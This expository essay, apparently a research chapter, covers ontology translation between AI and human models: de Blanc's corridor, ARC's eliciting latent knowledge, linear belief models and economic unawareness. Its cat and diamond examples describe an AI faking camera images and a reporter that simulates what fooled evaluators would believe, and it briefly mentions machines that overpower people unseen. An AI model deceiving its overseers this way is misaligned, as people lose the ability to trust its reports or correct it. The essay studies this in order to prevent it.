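The corridor has the same structure when reversed, so that structure alone cannot distinguish left from right. If each model had its own names for the actions and readings, and the translation could match these freely, a map that reversed the corridor would score just as well and would send the agent to the wrong end. The shared names prevent this. In the earlier case of six ordered states, one known pair was enough to choose between the two remaining matchings. Here the sensor supplies two such pairs, one at each end, and the shared actions fix the direction. Newman thought Russell needed this kind of outside knowledge,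 which here comes from the assumption that the agent keeps the same body.

De Blanc acknowledged this limit, and the first extension he suggests is to handle agents whose sensors or motors change. The method needs such an extension before it can compare a person with an AI system that has different senses and actions. Even when the two share observations, the correspondence can remain undecided.

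He also leaves open what to do when the two models use time steps of different sizes. Suppose each of the four old cells were really two smaller ones. An obvious function would map each small cell to the old cell that contains it, but one step would now cover half the distance, so the moves would no longer match. Continuous models and larger, structured ones raise further problems. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and presents it as a starting point.

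### Later criticism and alternatives

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter thought it "highly premature" to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical problems about choosing an ontology remained. Another asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The paper fixes the order of the two distributions by treating each model's own matrices as the truth, but it doesn't justify the choice of measure. This divergence becomes infinite if a map gives zero probability to something that can happen, so it favours maps that spread their probability over more outcomes.

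In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits de Blanc with first defining the problem but argues that it is several problems. Some changes of model alter only the level of detail. In those cases, a bridge law linking a term in one theory to a term in another may provide the translation directly, as in the molecular theory of heat. Other changes concern the context in which a goal applies. The corridor's five new cells do not subdivide the four old ones, so the change is not simply one of detail, and no ready-made rule covers the middle cell. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) still lists ontological crises among the open problems for agents that are part of the world they model.

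Some later formal work assumes more of the correspondence from the start. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, takes the list of compatible worlds as given and asks what single model could underlie both descriptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation that must convert one ontology's descriptions exactly into the other's. Both ontologies describe the same set of items, so the paper assumes the common set that de Blanc had to construct.

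Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, avoids translation by changing what the programmers specify. If two states have different rewards but no experiment can tell them apart, an agent cannot learn which one it is in. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to states defined by what the agent would observe under every course of action, so any model with the same actions and observations inherits the rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function there is an experiment whose result gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. "Step left and see whether you are at the left end" is one such experiment, and its result in the new middle cell is a definite "no". The programmers must still choose it over the experiment that gives "yes" there.

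Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's translated goals satisfy the conditions on such rewards. If no experiment can distinguish a state from a lottery over other states, the state's reward must equal the lottery's average reward, and Kosoy sees no reason why the translation should preserve this equality. Extending a reward from one model's states to all states of this kind is a separate problem, which Kosoy leaves open. Kosoy considers choosing the extension that varies least or the one with the shortest description, but notes that the extension that varies least is usually not unique.

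## Two correspondences that fit the same camera images

In the corridor, the shared sensors determined where the two ends mapped but not where the middle cell did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a worse case, in which two correspondences agree on everything people have checked but disagree about something people care about. He and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later included this case in their report on eliciting latent knowledge. They announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, where they describe the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

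Christiano's human model has a set S of states, a probability distribution P over them, a set Ω of possible observations, such as videos, and a function O that gives the observation each state would produce. The AI's model has its own states S′, distribution P′ and function O′, but the same Ω. The intended correspondence is a function c: S′ → S. If the AI's states describe small parts and the human model's states describe whole objects, c groups the parts into objects. To answer a question as intended, the AI infers the probabilities of its own states from its observations, uses c to convert them into probabilities of states in S, and bases its answer on those.

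Another route from S′ to S goes through the observations. One starts with an AI state s′, works out what the camera would show, and asks what a person who saw this would infer. Christiano calls this indirect map c∗:

c∗(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Its value is a probability distribution over human states, and computing it requires no translation between the two sets of states.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a system that answers using c a direct translator and one that answers using c∗ a human simulator. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, while the owners watch through a camera. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show under each possible plan. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still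 there. The owners need an honest reporter because a plan that fools the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief.

### A real cat, a faked image and an empty room

Christiano illustrates the two maps with a cat instead of a diamond. In this example, the human model has three states: "real" (a cat is in the room), "faked" (there is no cat, but someone has hacked the camera to show one) and "empty" (there is no cat and the camera works). The AI has matching states real′, faked′ and empty′. It can tell real′ from faked′, perhaps because it was the one that hacked the camera, although the camera shows the same image in both.

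Before looking, a person gives the three states probabilities of 0.495, 0.005 and 0.5. On seeing a cat, they conclude that it is real with probability 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. Christiano ignores the small remainder and lets c∗ send both real′ and faked′ to "real":

| AI state | Camera shows | Counterpart under c | Counterpart under c∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| real′ | cat | real | real |
| faked′ | cat | faked | real |
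| empty′ | empty room | empty | empty |

The human concept "cat present" has the blocks {real} and {faked, empty}. Its pullback along c has the blocks {real′} and {faked′, empty′}, while its pullback along c∗ has the blocks {real′, faked′} and {empty′}. The refinement check then gives different verdicts on the AI's partitions:

| AI partition | Check under c | Check under c∗ |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows: {real′, faked′}, {empty′} | fails | passes |
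| Whether there is a cat: {real′}, {faked′, empty′} | passes | fails |
| Full state: {real′}, {faked′}, {empty′} | passes | passes |

The partition that tracks actual cats passes the check under the right correspondence and fails under the wrong one, c∗. A partition that records only the camera image does the opposite. Someone who ran the check with c∗ would therefore reject the AI concept they were looking for and accept one that a hacked camera can fool.

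The camera partition is guaranteed to refine every human concept pulled back along c∗, because c∗ depends on the AI state only through the image and so gives any two AI states with the same image the same human counterpart. The AI's full state has this guarantee under any function, but the camera partition is much coarser. Even an AI partition with a single block refines the concept "the camera shows what is there", because no AI state has "faked" as its counterpart under c∗ and the concept therefore never varies.

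These results depend on ignoring the remaining 1 per cent. If we keep it, c∗ pairs each of real′ and faked′ with both "real" and "faked". No AI partition then determines whether a cat is present, because the answer varies within a single AI state. The camera image still exactly determines the person's degree of belief, which is 0.99 after a cat image and 0 after an image of an empty room. A human simulator reports this belief, and would still report 0.99 even if half the cat images were fakes.

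### Data that cannot separate the two maps

Suppose the training data contains no camera tampering, so only real′ and empty′ occur. Both maps send real′ to "real" and empty′ to "empty", so both reporters give the same answers and the data can't favour either. On these two states, the camera partition also refines "cat present" under c, and it stops doing so only when faked′ is added.

Adding examples of clumsy tampering does not help pick out the right reporter. Let "flawed" be a state in which the faked image has a visible join. A person who sees the join infers tampering, so c∗ sends flawed′ to "flawed", as c does. The two maps differ only when the tampering fools the person, who then labels the image "cat present", as the human simulator would. More labels from the person therefore either fit both reporters equally well or favour the wrong one.

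Christiano and colleagues considered richer sources of labels. A second person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way the observer would miss, and supply the labels. This defeats a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that draws the best possible inferences within the human model, since that reporter would also consider the trick the operator used. AI assistants could teach people more, which would improve P and with it c∗. But training might give the predictor knowledge that would take far more computation to reach by anything resembling human science, and the reporter would still miss tampering that relied on it. People could also adopt whichever model predicts the videos best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and they would still have to find a correspondence.

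These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor works internally, so they reject a proposal if they find one coherent story of how it could fail. They also think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on.

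### Whether the intended map takes longer to specify

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training may favour the one with the shorter description. Christiano argued that this could be the human simulator. Both reporters need the AI's model and an understanding of language. The direct translator also needs c, while the human simulator also needs the human model (S, P and O), so the comparison is between the length of c and the length of the human model. The AI's model and the human model describe the same world and agree about ordinary observations, which shortens the description of the human model.

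The AI's model and c together largely determine the human model, so choosing c is an indirect way to specify it. Christiano asked whether this is efficient. If people arrive at their model by searching for a simple one that predicts well, then a direct description of it should be close to the shortest. A randomly chosen c is not especially likely to produce such a model, so picking out the right c could take much more information than describing the model directly.

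Christiano was not very confident in this argument. He thought c might narrow down the human model enough to offset the information needed to specify c, or that c might have a short description given both models and the requirement that they be consistent. He also thought that comparing the lengths properly required concrete examples of the two models and the map, which he did not have.

The later report begins from the opposite intuition, that a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, especially if the reporter answers only one type of question. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain the human concepts and all the relations between them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human model has a fixed size but c can grow with the predictor. If a predictor represents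 rigid bodies, counting the people in a room is fairly easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translation longer, until simulating the human is shorter. They concede that the example is not realistic and that physics has only so many layers.

A penalty on computing time faces a similar but weaker objection. The predictor has already done most of the inference that a direct translator needs, while a human simulator must do its own. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some training set would be hard enough to make this difference decisive, and they left the idea open.

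### Constraints on the map

Christiano also looked for a property that c has and c∗ lacks, and one candidate is continuity. The state faked′ is close to other states with hacked cameras, including ones in which the hack is visible, and c sends all of these to human states with hacked cameras. The indirect map c∗ sends faked′ to "real" but its close neighbour flawed′ to "flawed".

To make this precise, Christiano takes changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera turned slightly to the left". Let f(t, s) be the human state that results from applying the change t to s, and let f′(t, s′) be the AI's version. The requirement is that changing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing:

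c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Suppose that turning the camera leaves a real cat in view but exposes the join in a faked image. Then f′ takes faked′ to flawed′, and f takes "faked" to "flawed" and "real" to "real". The intended map satisfies the condition, since both routes from faked′ end at "flawed". The indirect map fails, because one route ends at "flawed" and the other at "real". (De Blanc's procedure would separate the two maps in the same way if turning the camera were one of the shared actions.)

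The condition is weak because someone has to supply f′. If f′ is learned along with the map, training can produce an f′ that takes faked′ to real′. Both routes under c∗ then end at "real" and the condition holds. Christiano saw no way to learn such changes in the AI's own states without using c∗ to derive them from the human model. One could assume that small changes to the AI's internal description correspond to small changes in the world, but he considered such assumptions very brittle.

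His other main proposal was to make better observations. A human simulator matches the training answers only by reproducing everything that people observed. If AI helpers kept designing more ingenious sensors, observation might become so complex that c would be the simpler map. But if people did not understand the principles behind a sensor, they would have to ask an AI what its readings meant, which brings back the original problem. The helpers might also run out of useful sensors to build, or the simulator might find a shortcut that predicts the result without representing the sensors in detail. Christiano also found it odd that people would need new hardware to extract a fact that the AI already knows.

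The Alignment Research Center later invited outside proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because c∗ gives the same answer for all AI states with the same image. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's state as a random seed. Given a cat image, it picks "real" or "faked" according to the person's probabilities, using irrelevant details of the AI's state to make the choice. This turns c∗ into a function from AI states to human states, so the AI's full state passes every check, even though the choice between "real" and "faked" is noise.

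### What the intended map throws away

Even the right c loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human model does not, c discards where the bacteria are, and in the human model Alice falls ill at unpredictable times. The refinement check can't detect this loss because it tests whether human concepts are recoverable from the AI's, and they can all be recoverable while the AI represents a great deal that no human concept covers.

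Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. An AI might build tiny machines that could overpower everyone, and c would translate the result as a world in which people are in control. He later came to think, tentatively, that what c discards matters only if it has consequences people can understand. People want to stay safe and to think well about what they want, and they have concepts for both. If the machines biased people's decisions by nudging apparently random events in their brains, those events would show a pattern favouring some outcome. An AI that knew of this bias could report it without explaining the machines. If people stay safe and keep learning, they may eventually understand the machines as well.

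This argument assumes that the people are otherwise competitive with their AI and that the reporter answers honestly about the consequences. If the machines also hack the cameras, a human simulator will report that nothing is wrong. Christiano therefore regarded corrupted observations as the problem that had to be solved, and thought the problem of missing concepts might not need a solution.

The report therefore considers only questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer. It also considers concepts that fit the world badly. Suppose people explain influenza by miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model has viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, since the virus produces the pattern people call miasma, but it should not give that answer if someone poisoned the guests, even though they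 look equally ill. The intended map therefore has to depend on the causes of what people see, but people's theory of those causes need not be accurate.

### Linear translations between ontologies

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré suggest modelling what the evaluators believed. If the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

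In this framework, a trajectory is a complete course of events. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature the human cares about, such as "the hand grasps the ball", and the map from trajectories to true strengths is the human's ontology. A second map, the feature belief function, gives the human's believed strengths after each observation. The value of a trajectory is the sum of its true strengths, each multiplied by a fixed but unknown weight, and the human's feedback is the same sum with believed strengths. In the cat example, c supplies the true strengths and c∗ the believed ones, so the method needs both maps.

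Let the features be "cat" and "tampering", with weights u and v. A cat image leads the person to believe there is a cat and no tampering, so the feedback is u, and an empty room earns 0. These two observations don't determine v. If the person also sees the flawed fake, they believe there is tampering and no cat, so their feedback is v. An undetected fake, which truly contains tampering and no cat, is therefore worth v, although the person would have scored it u. Lang and Forré call a model complete if the feedback determines every such value. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every trajectory are a linear combination of believed strengths. People can therefore misjudge some observations, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem.

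Clumsy fakes could not distinguish c from c∗ when training had to find the map. They are enough to determine the value of tampering here, but only because both maps are given in this calculation.

Nobody can write down a person's true belief model, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can stand in for it. A model covers the true one if, for every assignment of weights the true model allows, it has an assignment that gives the same values and feedback. They prove that this holds exactly when there is a morphism, a linear map from the true model's weights to the other model's weights that preserves values and feedback. If the covering model is also complete, the feedback determines the correct values. Such a model always exists, as they point out, because a model with the single feature "goodness" always represents the human's values and feedback, but one must already know the values to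 know that model.

A linear ontology translation guarantees covering. It is a linear map that turns the AI's feature strengths for each trajectory into the human's true strengths, and the AI-side beliefs for each observation into the human's beliefs. A linear map can do the first exactly when every linear relation among the AI's vectors of strengths also holds among the human's. In particular, if two trajectories have the same AI vector, their difference is zero, so their human vectors must also be equal. This special case is the refinement condition, with the set of trajectories as the common set.

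Linear translation is a stricter test than refinement. Suppose the AI has two on-or-off features and the human concept is "exactly one of them is on". The AI's features determine the concept, so refinement holds. But the AI vectors satisfy (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1) + (0,0), while the corresponding human values add up to 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so no linear map can translate the features into the concept. A small common set can make even this stricter test uninformative. If the AI's vectors for 500 trajectories are linearly independent, which is possible with 500 or more neurons, a linear translation exists to any human features, including ones assigned at random.

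Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large pretrained model as the covering model's features. Their plan makes three demands on it:

- The activations must contain every human feature in linear form. As support, they cite sparse autoencoders, which learn linear maps from a language model's activations to features that people can interpret. An exact translation also requires great capability. If "this conjecture is true" is a human feature, the activations must encode whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.
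- A second version of the model must misread observations as the human does, in the same internal features. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable stage of its training. They call this the most speculative part, since a prompt that changes what a model writes may not change its activations accordingly.
- The activations for observations must span those for all trajectories, which requires observations varied enough for people to notice every kind of problem at least sometimes.

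One would fit a linear scoring rule to the human's feedback, using the version of the model that shares the human's misreadings, and then apply the same rule to the original model's activations. This would not require finding the translation itself, but the fitted rule loses its guarantee if no linear translation exists.

### Later attempts to choose between translations

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a smaller example of translations that fit equally well. A model has two concepts with Latin labels, and a translation to English concepts satisfies all the formal conditions even though each Latin label means the opposite of its English counterpart. One remedy is to fix the translation before training. Another is to train a probe to match each Latin concept with the English one it most resembles, and then swap the labels. But a probe needs labelled cases, and labels from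 people who see only the camera image do not distinguish c from c∗.

In the cat example, c∗ competes with c even though the two sets of states match one to one, so differences between the sets are not the only source of trouble. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets such differences aside and proves that sufficiently capable and well-informed agents are honest exactly when they are truthful. Correct evaluation therefore rewards honesty, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do outside training. *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses the differences and studies when one agent can guarantee that its latent variables are a function of another's.

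*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how a reporter generalises. It trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and conditions its answers on the level. At deployment, the model is conditioned on an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will draw on what it knows instead of on what a limited judge would believe. Unlike a single set of human labels, the training data includes examples of how the right answer changes as the evaluator sees more. But no training example comes from the ideal evaluator, so a model that reports what it knows and one that simulates the strongest evaluator seen in training can agree at every training level and still differ at deployment.

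## An owner and a buyer who are unaware of different things

In Christiano's cat example, the human and AI states matched one to one, and the difficulty was finding out which matched which. The matching is harder if each description lacks something the other contains. Economists study such gaps under the name "unawareness". Someone who is unaware of a possibility has never conceived of it, which is different from being ignorant, or having considered the possibility without knowing whether it holds.

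*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) describes a firm's owner and a potential buyer. The firm is currently worth 100 talers. A lawsuit would lower its value by 10 talers, and an innovation would raise it by 10. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen. The owner's states are "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and the buyer's are "innovation" and "no innovation", so the two sets share no states.

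Economists usually represent knowledge with a single set of states, but a theorem from 1998 appears to show that such a set cannot represent unawareness. This appears to rule out the obvious remedy, a single set of four states, one for each combination.

### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

In the usual model, a set Ω contains all the states of the world, and an event is a subset of Ω. A person's information partitions Ω into blocks of states they cannot tell apart. The person knows an event E at a state if the block containing that state lies inside E. Their information partition therefore refines a concept if and only if they always know which block of the concept they are in.

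Such a person always knows what they do not know. If a block is not wholly inside E, the person does not know E at any state in the block. The whole block then lies inside the event "they do not know E", so they know this event. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, point out that this is absurd for unforeseen possibilities. Someone having a house built may never have thought that city regulations could forbid the planned driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and he also doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

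Some economists therefore gave up partitions and listed, for each state, the states that the person considers possible. Suppose a dog barks at any human intruder, a cat howls at any intruding dog, and Watson hears nothing. He doesn't realize that the silence means there was no intruder, so he still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a dog intruder and no intruder. He does not know whether there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, then in this model Watson is aware of the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder". It seems unreasonable that he could be aware of exactly what he is unaware of.

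Dekel and colleagues exclude such cases with three axioms. Let K(E) be the set of states at which a person knows E, U(E) be the set at which they are unaware of E, and ¬ stand for the complement of a set.

| Axiom | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event | KU(E) = ∅ |
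| AU introspection | Someone unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) |

Suppose a person is unaware of E. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of the event U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that they do not know that they do not know U(E). But by KU introspection, nobody knows U(E) at any state, so the event that they do not know U(E) is the whole set of states, Ω. The person therefore does not know Ω. This is impossible if knowledge comes from a list of possible states, since every such list lies inside Ω, so in these models nobody is ever unaware of anything.

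One could drop the assumption that people always know Ω. Dekel and colleagues reply that anyone who is aware of an event should at least know trivial truths about it, such as "E implies E". Trivial truths hold at every state, so knowing one amounts to knowing Ω. Someone who does not know Ω is then unaware of every event and, by plausibility, knows nothing, so anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

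They trace the problem to two assumptions: every statement is either true or false in every state, and whether a person knows or is aware of a statement depends only on the set of states where it is true. The states have to serve both as the analyst's descriptions of the world and as the person's own. The buyer's own states should not include anything about a lawsuit, but all four states in Ω do. The buyer's information partition has a single block containing all four states, and so does the partition of an outsider who has considered both issues and knows neither answer. The partition therefore does not distinguish unawareness from ignorance.

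### Four spaces joined by projections

Heifetz and colleagues replace the single set with a lattice of separate state spaces, ordered by how much each can express. For the firm, there are four:

| Issues the space can express | Number of states | Who considers these states |
|---|---|---|
| innovation and lawsuit | 4 | neither party |
| innovation | 2 | the buyer |
| lawsuit | 2 | the owner |
| none | 1 | each party, in the other's opinion |

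A projection maps each richer space to each poorer one by dropping the issues the poorer space lacks. The state "innovation and lawsuit" projects to "innovation" in the buyer's space and to "lawsuit" in the owner's.

An event consists of a set of states in one space and every state in a richer space that projects into that set. The event "there is a lawsuit" therefore contains three of the nine states, one from the owner's space and two from the four-state space. "There is no lawsuit" contains another three. The remaining three, the buyer's two states and the single blank state, belong to neither event. The buyer is unaware of the lawsuit because he considers only states that belong to neither event.

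This avoids the theorem because each space has its own trivial truth. The buyer knows "there is an innovation or there isn't", but he cannot express the event "there is a lawsuit or there isn't" and does not know it. Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three axioms hold, along with the requirement that people know trivial truths about whatever they are aware of.

The model also explains how both parties can expect to gain from a trade when their willingness to trade is common knowledge, which cannot happen in a standard model in which people know only truths. Suppose the buyer offers 100 talers. He thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110, and the owner thinks it is worth 90 or 100, so both want to trade. Each believes that the other considers only the blank state, where the firm is worth exactly 100, and so has no reason to refuse. Pooling the nine states into one ordinary set preserves the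 trade, but the parties then consider only states other than the true one, and the 1998 theorem applies again.

To compare the two descriptions by refinement, one can pull both back to the four-state space. The table shows the firm's value in each state, assuming the two effects add up:

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 100 | 110 |
| No innovation | 90 | 100 |

The owner's description divides the table into columns, and the buyer's divides it into rows. Both columns overlap both rows, so neither description refines the other.

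This result follows from the four-state space containing every combination. In any such space, one party's description refines another's exactly when it includes every issue in the other's. If it does, dropping any extra issues gives the other party's state. If it lacks an issue, the first party can't distinguish two states that differ only on that issue, but the second party can. The refinement check therefore provides no information beyond a list of the issues each party has thought of.

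Suppose, however, that a competitor will sue if and only if the firm innovates. Then only two of the four combinations can occur, and on these two states each description refines the other. The owner's answer about the lawsuit determines the buyer's answer about the innovation, although the owner has never thought of an innovation. So one person's concept can be recoverable from another's even when the second person is unaware of that concept.

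### What the projections require

Besides being functions, the projections must meet three conditions:

- **The projections are onto.** Every state in a poorer space must be the counterpart of some richer state. An owner who fears a lawsuit under a law that no longer exists would break this condition if the richer space left out such lawsuits.
- **They agree with one another.** Dropping issues in stages must give the same result as dropping them all at once. If the richest space also covered a strike, one could reach the owner's space by dropping the strike and then the innovation, or the innovation and then the strike. Both routes must give the same answer about the lawsuit.
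- **Each issue keeps its identity across spaces.** "Lawsuit" must mean the same in the owner's space as in the four-state space.

The mathematics does not guarantee the last condition. Suppose the projection sent the two states with a lawsuit to the owner's "no lawsuit", and the other two to "lawsuit". It would still be onto and agree with the other projections. Since the owner considers both of his states possible, what he knows and is aware of would still fit the model's conditions. The pullback would also have the same blocks. Heifetz and colleagues state that phrases such as "richer vocabulary" express an intended interpretation and are not part of the formal definition. The correspondence therefore comes from the names of the issues, as it came from the names of the sensors and motors in de Blanc's corridor.

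### Two ways to divide an oil price

Matching issues by name works for the firm because each party lacks an entire issue, but it is not enough when both have the issue and divide it differently. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025) consider two people discussing the price of oil. One describes it in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, and in the example 100 yuan is worth exactly 15 dollars.

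A price between 500 and 700 yuan is between 75 and 105 dollars, and no range in steps of 10 dollars matches this exactly. Guerdjikova and colleagues give it two approximate translations. The inner translation, "80 to 100 dollars", is the most general dollar statement that implies the original. The outer translation, "70 to 110 dollars", is the most specific dollar statement that the original implies. The two coincide only when the translation is exact, as with 400 to 600 yuan, which is 60 to 90 dollars.

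Whether one description refines the other depends on the exchange rate:

| Value of 100 yuan | Dollar steps refine yuan steps | Yuan steps refine dollar steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | no | yes |
| 10 dollars | yes | yes |
| 15 dollars | no | no |
| 20 dollars | yes | no |

One can build a richer space with a boundary at every multiple of 10 or 15 dollars and project it onto both descriptions, but only after someone supplies the exchange rate. For the firm, one can construct the four-state space by combining every answer about the lawsuit with every answer about the innovation. For oil, most combinations are impossible, such as "0 to 10 dollars" with "600 to 700 yuan", and one cannot tell which from either description alone.

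Sometimes even knowing the exchange rate is not enough to translate a statement about prices. Suppose the person who counts in yuan knows that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, and the person who counts in dollars has never considered this. "Below 200 yuan" then has no outer translation, because no dollar statement covers all the prices it allows. A projection would have to map negative prices to non-negative ones.

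Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that a joint state space exists exactly when there is a consistent translation between the two languages. Among other things, consistency requires the inner translation to imply the outer one, and the translations in the two directions to fit together. Every exchange rate in the table gives a consistent translation, so the theorem cannot be used to choose between them. Guerdjikova and colleagues remark that the maps into the joint language "contain all the information about how the two languages relate to each other".

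### The case for a single set of worlds

The strongest defence of a single set is that both parties describe the same world. A complete description of how the world might be specifies whether there is a lawsuit, whether there is an innovation and what oil costs in any currency. The set of all such descriptions, or possible worlds, would then be common to any two parties, whatever each had overlooked.

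Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, used a similar idea. His "grand world" covers everything that could matter to a person's decisions over a lifetime. In practice, people reason about a "small world", a partition of the grand world in which each state groups many grand-world states. The owner and the buyer use different partitions.

This defence works only if the 1998 theorem leaves room for unawareness in some models with a single set of states. Fritz and Lederman (2015) argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* that it does. Dekel and colleagues impose their axioms at every state, but some states may be in a model only to describe what a person fails to know, and there is no reason for the axioms to hold at those. Fritz and Lederman give an example with four states. Each state has a partition, and the person is aware of an event at that state if the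 event is a union of the partition's blocks.

| True state | States the person considers possible | Awareness partition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

Suppose that only state 1 represents a real situation. At state 1, the person is unaware of the event {2}, because it splits a block. They are also unaware of {2} at states 3 and 4, so the event "they are unaware of {2}" is {1, 3, 4}. At state 1 they are unaware of this event too, as AU introspection requires, and the other two axioms also hold there. At state 3 the person knows that they are unaware of {2}, which violates KU introspection, but state 3 is not a situation that the model is meant to describe.

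Fritz and Lederman then raise a different difficulty. Suppose that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F, and that anyone aware of an event is aware of its negation. Any event E is the same set as "E and Ω", so someone aware of E is aware of Ω, and therefore of its negation, the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so someone aware of E would be aware of every event.

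They reject the assumption about "E and F", because events, unlike sentences, do not have parts. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" is true in no state, so it describes the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". Someone can conceive of this event using the concept of a sheep, without having the concept of a black hole. This seems right if awareness is a relation to events. It also means the model cannot distinguish two concepts that sort every possible world in the same way.

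Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, keeps a single set of states but lets states leave questions open. For the firm, this set could contain the same nine states as the lattice, ordered by how specific they are. The blank state is the least specific, "lawsuit" is one way of making it more specific, and "lawsuit and innovation" is more specific still. A person is aware of an event if they can apply the distinction between it and its negation to every possibility they are aware of. The owner can divide the blank state into "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", but not into "innovation" and "no innovation". Unlike in the lattice, events obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not".

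Holliday avoids the 1998 theorem by weakening the plausibility axiom. Fritz and Lederman also doubt this axiom if awareness means attention, because people know there are more than four stars even when they are not thinking about stars. Holliday also observes that an event in the lattice amounts to a subset of the richest space together with a record of the event's subject matter. The lattice can therefore be rewritten in terms of one set.

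### Who supplies the map from worlds to states

These models avoid the 1998 theorem's conclusion, so unawareness alone is no reason to give up a single set. But comparing two parties on a set of worlds also requires a map from the worlds to each party's states. Heifetz and colleagues could write down both maps for the firm because they had thought of both issues, but neither the owner nor the buyer could have done so. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, retells the example with a single four-state space and a list of the sentences each party is aware of. He describes the states in such models as an outside analyst's descriptions, which the people in the model typically cannot access. Someone comparing their own concepts with an AI system's is in the owner's position rather than the analyst's.

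Describing worlds in more detail does not supply the maps. In one possible world, a competitor threatens to sue and the firm pays before the case reaches court. Even with every detail of what happened specified, someone still has to decide whether this counts as a "lawsuit" in the owner's sense. A defender can reply that facts about the owner's thoughts and habits settle this too. That may be true, but someone would still have to discover the map, as with Lewis's natural classes.

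A common set can exist without relating the two descriptions. The definition that Guerdjikova and colleagues use allows a joint state space to contain states that one of the parties cannot describe, so one can always form such a space by placing the two parties' state spaces side by side, with no overlap. Each party's statements keep their logical relations, but no state falls under both descriptions, so there is nothing to run the refinement check on.

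Savage's grand world leaves a similar gap. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil an omelette, Savage adds states to cover both answers, but only someone who has thought of the question can do this. He admitted he could not give general criteria for choosing a small world. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

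Savage also found that a small world can be a correct partition of the grand world and still lead to wrong probabilities. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and a convertible is worth 3 units to Jones if it is sunny and 1 if it rains. A ticket that wins the convertible in sunshine is worth 1.5 units, and one that wins it in rain is worth 0.5. If the small world treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value, we would infer from his choices that he gives sun a probability of 0.75. To detect the error, we have to know how the prize's value varies across the grand world, and Savage was dissatisfied that his test required this.

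Actual cases can sometimes replace possible worlds, as the stock of cartons did in the refrigerator example. Suppose the owner sorts the records of a hundred past firms by whether anyone sued them, and the buyer sorts the same records by whether the firms innovated. Each party then supplies their own map from the records to their categories. If two firms were sued and only one of them had innovated, that would be enough to show that the owner's sorting does not refine the buyer's.

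## Two agents who predict the same observations

The owner and the buyer can compare their concepts on a set of past firms because each can classify a firm from its record. But many human concepts concern things that can't be determined from any record. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, a person wants people they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. Happiness is a latent variable in this person's model of the world. If an AI system tried to learn this person's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds, it would learn only about what they notice in pictures.

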